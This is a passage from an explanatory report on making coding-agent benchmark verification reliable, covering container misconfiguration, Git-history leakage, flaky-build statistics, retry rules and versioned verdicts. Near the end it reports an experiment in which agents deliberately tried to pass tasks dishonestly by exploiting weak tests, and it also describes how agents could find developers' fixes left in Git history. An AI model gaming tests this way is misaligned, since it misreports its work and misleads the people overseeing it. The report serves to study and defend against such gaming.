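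A container's settings can also differ from its label. In one check, six of Amazon's containers labeled as having no outside network access could reach the internet. The service now measures its network access, memory limit, time zone and other conditions from inside the container before it grades anything.

A test can also fail before a fix and pass after it for a reason unrelated to the bug. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, rebuilt old bugs by moving the developers' later tests onto earlier code. Such a test may fail only because the old version lacks a supporting file. To catch this, they repeated each run in a fresh container from recorded set-up steps, then had a model examine whether the code change explained the failure. After all their checks, 172 of 522 candidate bugs remained. In one, from the monitoring tool Checkmk, four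 of the five tests that developers had changed with the fix also passed on the faulty version, so only one exposed the bug.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) adds checks on the grader's consistency. Grading the same work twice should give the same verdict and leave the work unchanged, and the order in which the grader scores attempts should not matter. An attempt should also fail if the agent states the right result without making the required changes.

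Finally, the agent's environment must not contain later versions of the project, where the agent could find the developers' fix. Deleting the later history may not remove it immediately, because Git can keep deleted versions in storage for some time. Cuadron and Gupta instead rebuilt each project's Git data from scratch, using only the history up to the starting point. They also removed other copies of the project and reset package information that named a future version.

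Researchers don't always remove the Git history from benchmark tasks. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports removing it for one benchmark but leaving the original Git data in place for SWE-Bench Pro. Both sides of each comparison started from the same copy, so any answers in it were equally available to both, but they could still have raised the overall scores.

### How often results change without a change in the code

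Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected nearly five million builds from 1,960 Java projects. A build here is one automatic run of a project's checks, usually including its tests. Developers reran 3.2% of the builds, and 67.73% of those rerun changed outcome. Jarmak (2026) cites both figures in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

The two percentages cover different sets of reruns. Ge and Zhang excluded about two thirds of the rerun builds before calculating the second, because the first attempt in those builds had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval. Their summary also gives the two percentages together without mentioning the exclusion.

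| Builds | Number | Share of all builds |
|---|---|---|
| All builds | 4,879,460 | 100% |
| Rerun for any reason | 155,488 | 3.2% |
| Rerun after waiting for approval | 102,878 | 2.1% |
| Other reruns | 52,610 | 1.1% |
| Other reruns that changed outcome | 35,634 | 0.73% |

Multiplying 3.2% by 67.73% would suggest that about 2.2% of builds are unstable, three times the share that Ge and Zhang observed. *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020) found that developers restarted 1.7% of builds on an older service. Ge and Zhang describe their 3.2% as nearly twice as high, but their rate is below 1.7% once the approvals are excluded.

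The true share of unstable builds is probably above 0.73%, because a build that runs only once can't show a change in outcome. Developers mostly rerun results they doubt, and a pass that should have been a failure is less likely to raise doubts. Of the builds that changed outcome, 29% needed more than one rerun. Unstable tests, network problems and trouble downloading other software were common causes of these changes.

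Unstable tests are hard to find in advance because they usually pass. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) estimates that one rerun is usually enough to show that a particular failure was a fluke, but that it takes about 170 reruns to be 95% confident that a test is stable. Ten reruns would find, on average, no more than a third of the unstable tests whose results don't depend on the order in which the tests run. The three runs that *SWE-rebench V2* used to screen its tasks would therefore mainly catch tests whose results change often.

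### Why retrying until a pass accepts more wrong patches

When a test fails, a developer may suspect a fluke and run it again. If the verifier does this automatically and stops at the first pass, it gives every wrong patch several chances to get through. For a wrong patch that passes a single run with probability q, the chance of at least one pass in k independent runs is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose 30 of 100 patches are correct. Because of an unstable test, a correct patch passes 95% of runs and a wrong one passes 10%.

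| Rule | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 28.5 | 7.0 | 80% |
| Up to 3 runs, stopping at the first pass | 30.0 | 19.0 | 61% |
| Up to 10 runs, stopping at the first pass | 30.0 | 45.6 | 40% |
| 3 runs, at least 2 passes | 29.8 | 2.0 | 94% |
| 3 runs, all passes | 25.7 | 0.1 | over 99% |

Allowing up to three runs accepts an average of 1.5 more correct patches, but also 12 more wrong ones. Running every patch three times and requiring two passes adds nearly as many correct patches while reducing the number of wrong ones. Under this second rule, unlike the first, the developer fixes the number of runs in advance and counts the failures too. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, so it would not apply if, for example, the network were down during all three.

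Cuadron and Gupta applied a strict version of this rule when they checked their tasks. They wrote that "a pass on rerun proves nondeterminism, never acceptability". They dropped four chains of requests because the results varied in identical environments.

Retrying is reasonable when the tests never ran properly. In SWE-Prometheus, Wu and colleagues allow a retry if the container fails to start or the verifier crashes, but not if a valid patch gives a wrong result, and they keep the record of the original run. Jarmak recommends a third verdict, "indeterminate", for when the verifier can't show that it ran on the intended patch. The remedy is to repeat the check before accepting or rejecting the patch.

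The verifier must also distinguish its own errors from those the patch may have caused. SplitBench treats a crash or timeout inside the patch's container as a failure, because the patch may have caused it. Only a fault outside the container, such as a failure of the container software, invalidates the attempt. Without this distinction, a patch that crashed the tests could get repeated attempts.

Faults in the verifier can also produce passes. An early version of Amazon's service could report a failed command as successful if the message with its result arrived in pieces. Yan and colleagues fixed this but could not tell from their records how often it had happened.

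### Why a verdict needs version numbers

A pass applies to one version of the patch, run with one version of the tests in one environment. If any of these changes, even slightly, the verifier has to run the tests again.

The underlying project also changes. A patch that passes on Monday can fail on Tuesday because someone else merged a change to the same function overnight. Tests go out of date as well. By the end of BOBA-Bench's chains, the developers' later work had replaced the behaviour checked by 24.5% of the earlier fail-to-pass tests. A correct patch for the final version could fail those tests, so Cuadron and Gupta stopped requiring them.

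Version records matter especially when a selector compares candidates. Suppose it tests five patches before a package update and five after. If the update breaks one test, the second group will look worse even if its patches are just as good. With a record of each environment, the developer could find the problem and rerun all ten patches under the same conditions.

Jarmak recommends recording the patch, the code it was applied to, the verifier, its settings and environment, the time and the raw result. Each repeat should get its own entry, to distinguish a patch that passed on the fifth attempt from one that passed on the first.

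Researchers identify the exact version of a file or environment by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes whenever they do. A name such as "the latest version" is too imprecise because it refers to different contents over time. The records in *Relic* (2026) include hashes of the starting code, the hidden tests and the evaluation program. Any change to the scoring code gives the evaluation program a new hash, while old results keep the hash of the program that produced them.

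### What perfect isolation would leave unmeasured

If no patch could affect its grader, the verifier would accurately report how each patch behaved on the tested inputs. But the patch that converts decimals to whole numbers would still pass the three tests for the list function. Cuadron and Gupta also acknowledge that no set of executable tests can stop a program from treating particular inputs as special cases.

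Houlamy and colleagues observed this limit when they had agents try to pass the converted tasks dishonestly, with access to all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the others exploited weak tests inherited from the original benchmarks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.

A test can be so weak that it can't fail. In SWE-Prometheus, Wu and colleagues compared the agents with a baseline that added the same standard set of files to ten projects without looking at the code. For one project, the files included a test that checks only whether true is true. The test passed on a clean copy, but a separate tool found 117 errors in the code.

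They also measured how the strength of a project's checks affected how much damage they found. They deliberately introduced faults into the code and recorded whether the checks for existing behaviour caught them. In the 24 projects whose checks caught the faults, agents appeared to break existing behaviour in 13% of attempts. In the 27 projects whose checks missed them, the figure was 8%, and in three projects whose checks could detect almost nothing, it was zero. The last group had only 28 attempts, and the projects may differ in other ways. But judged by breakage rates alone, the agents would look safest in the projects with the weakest checks.
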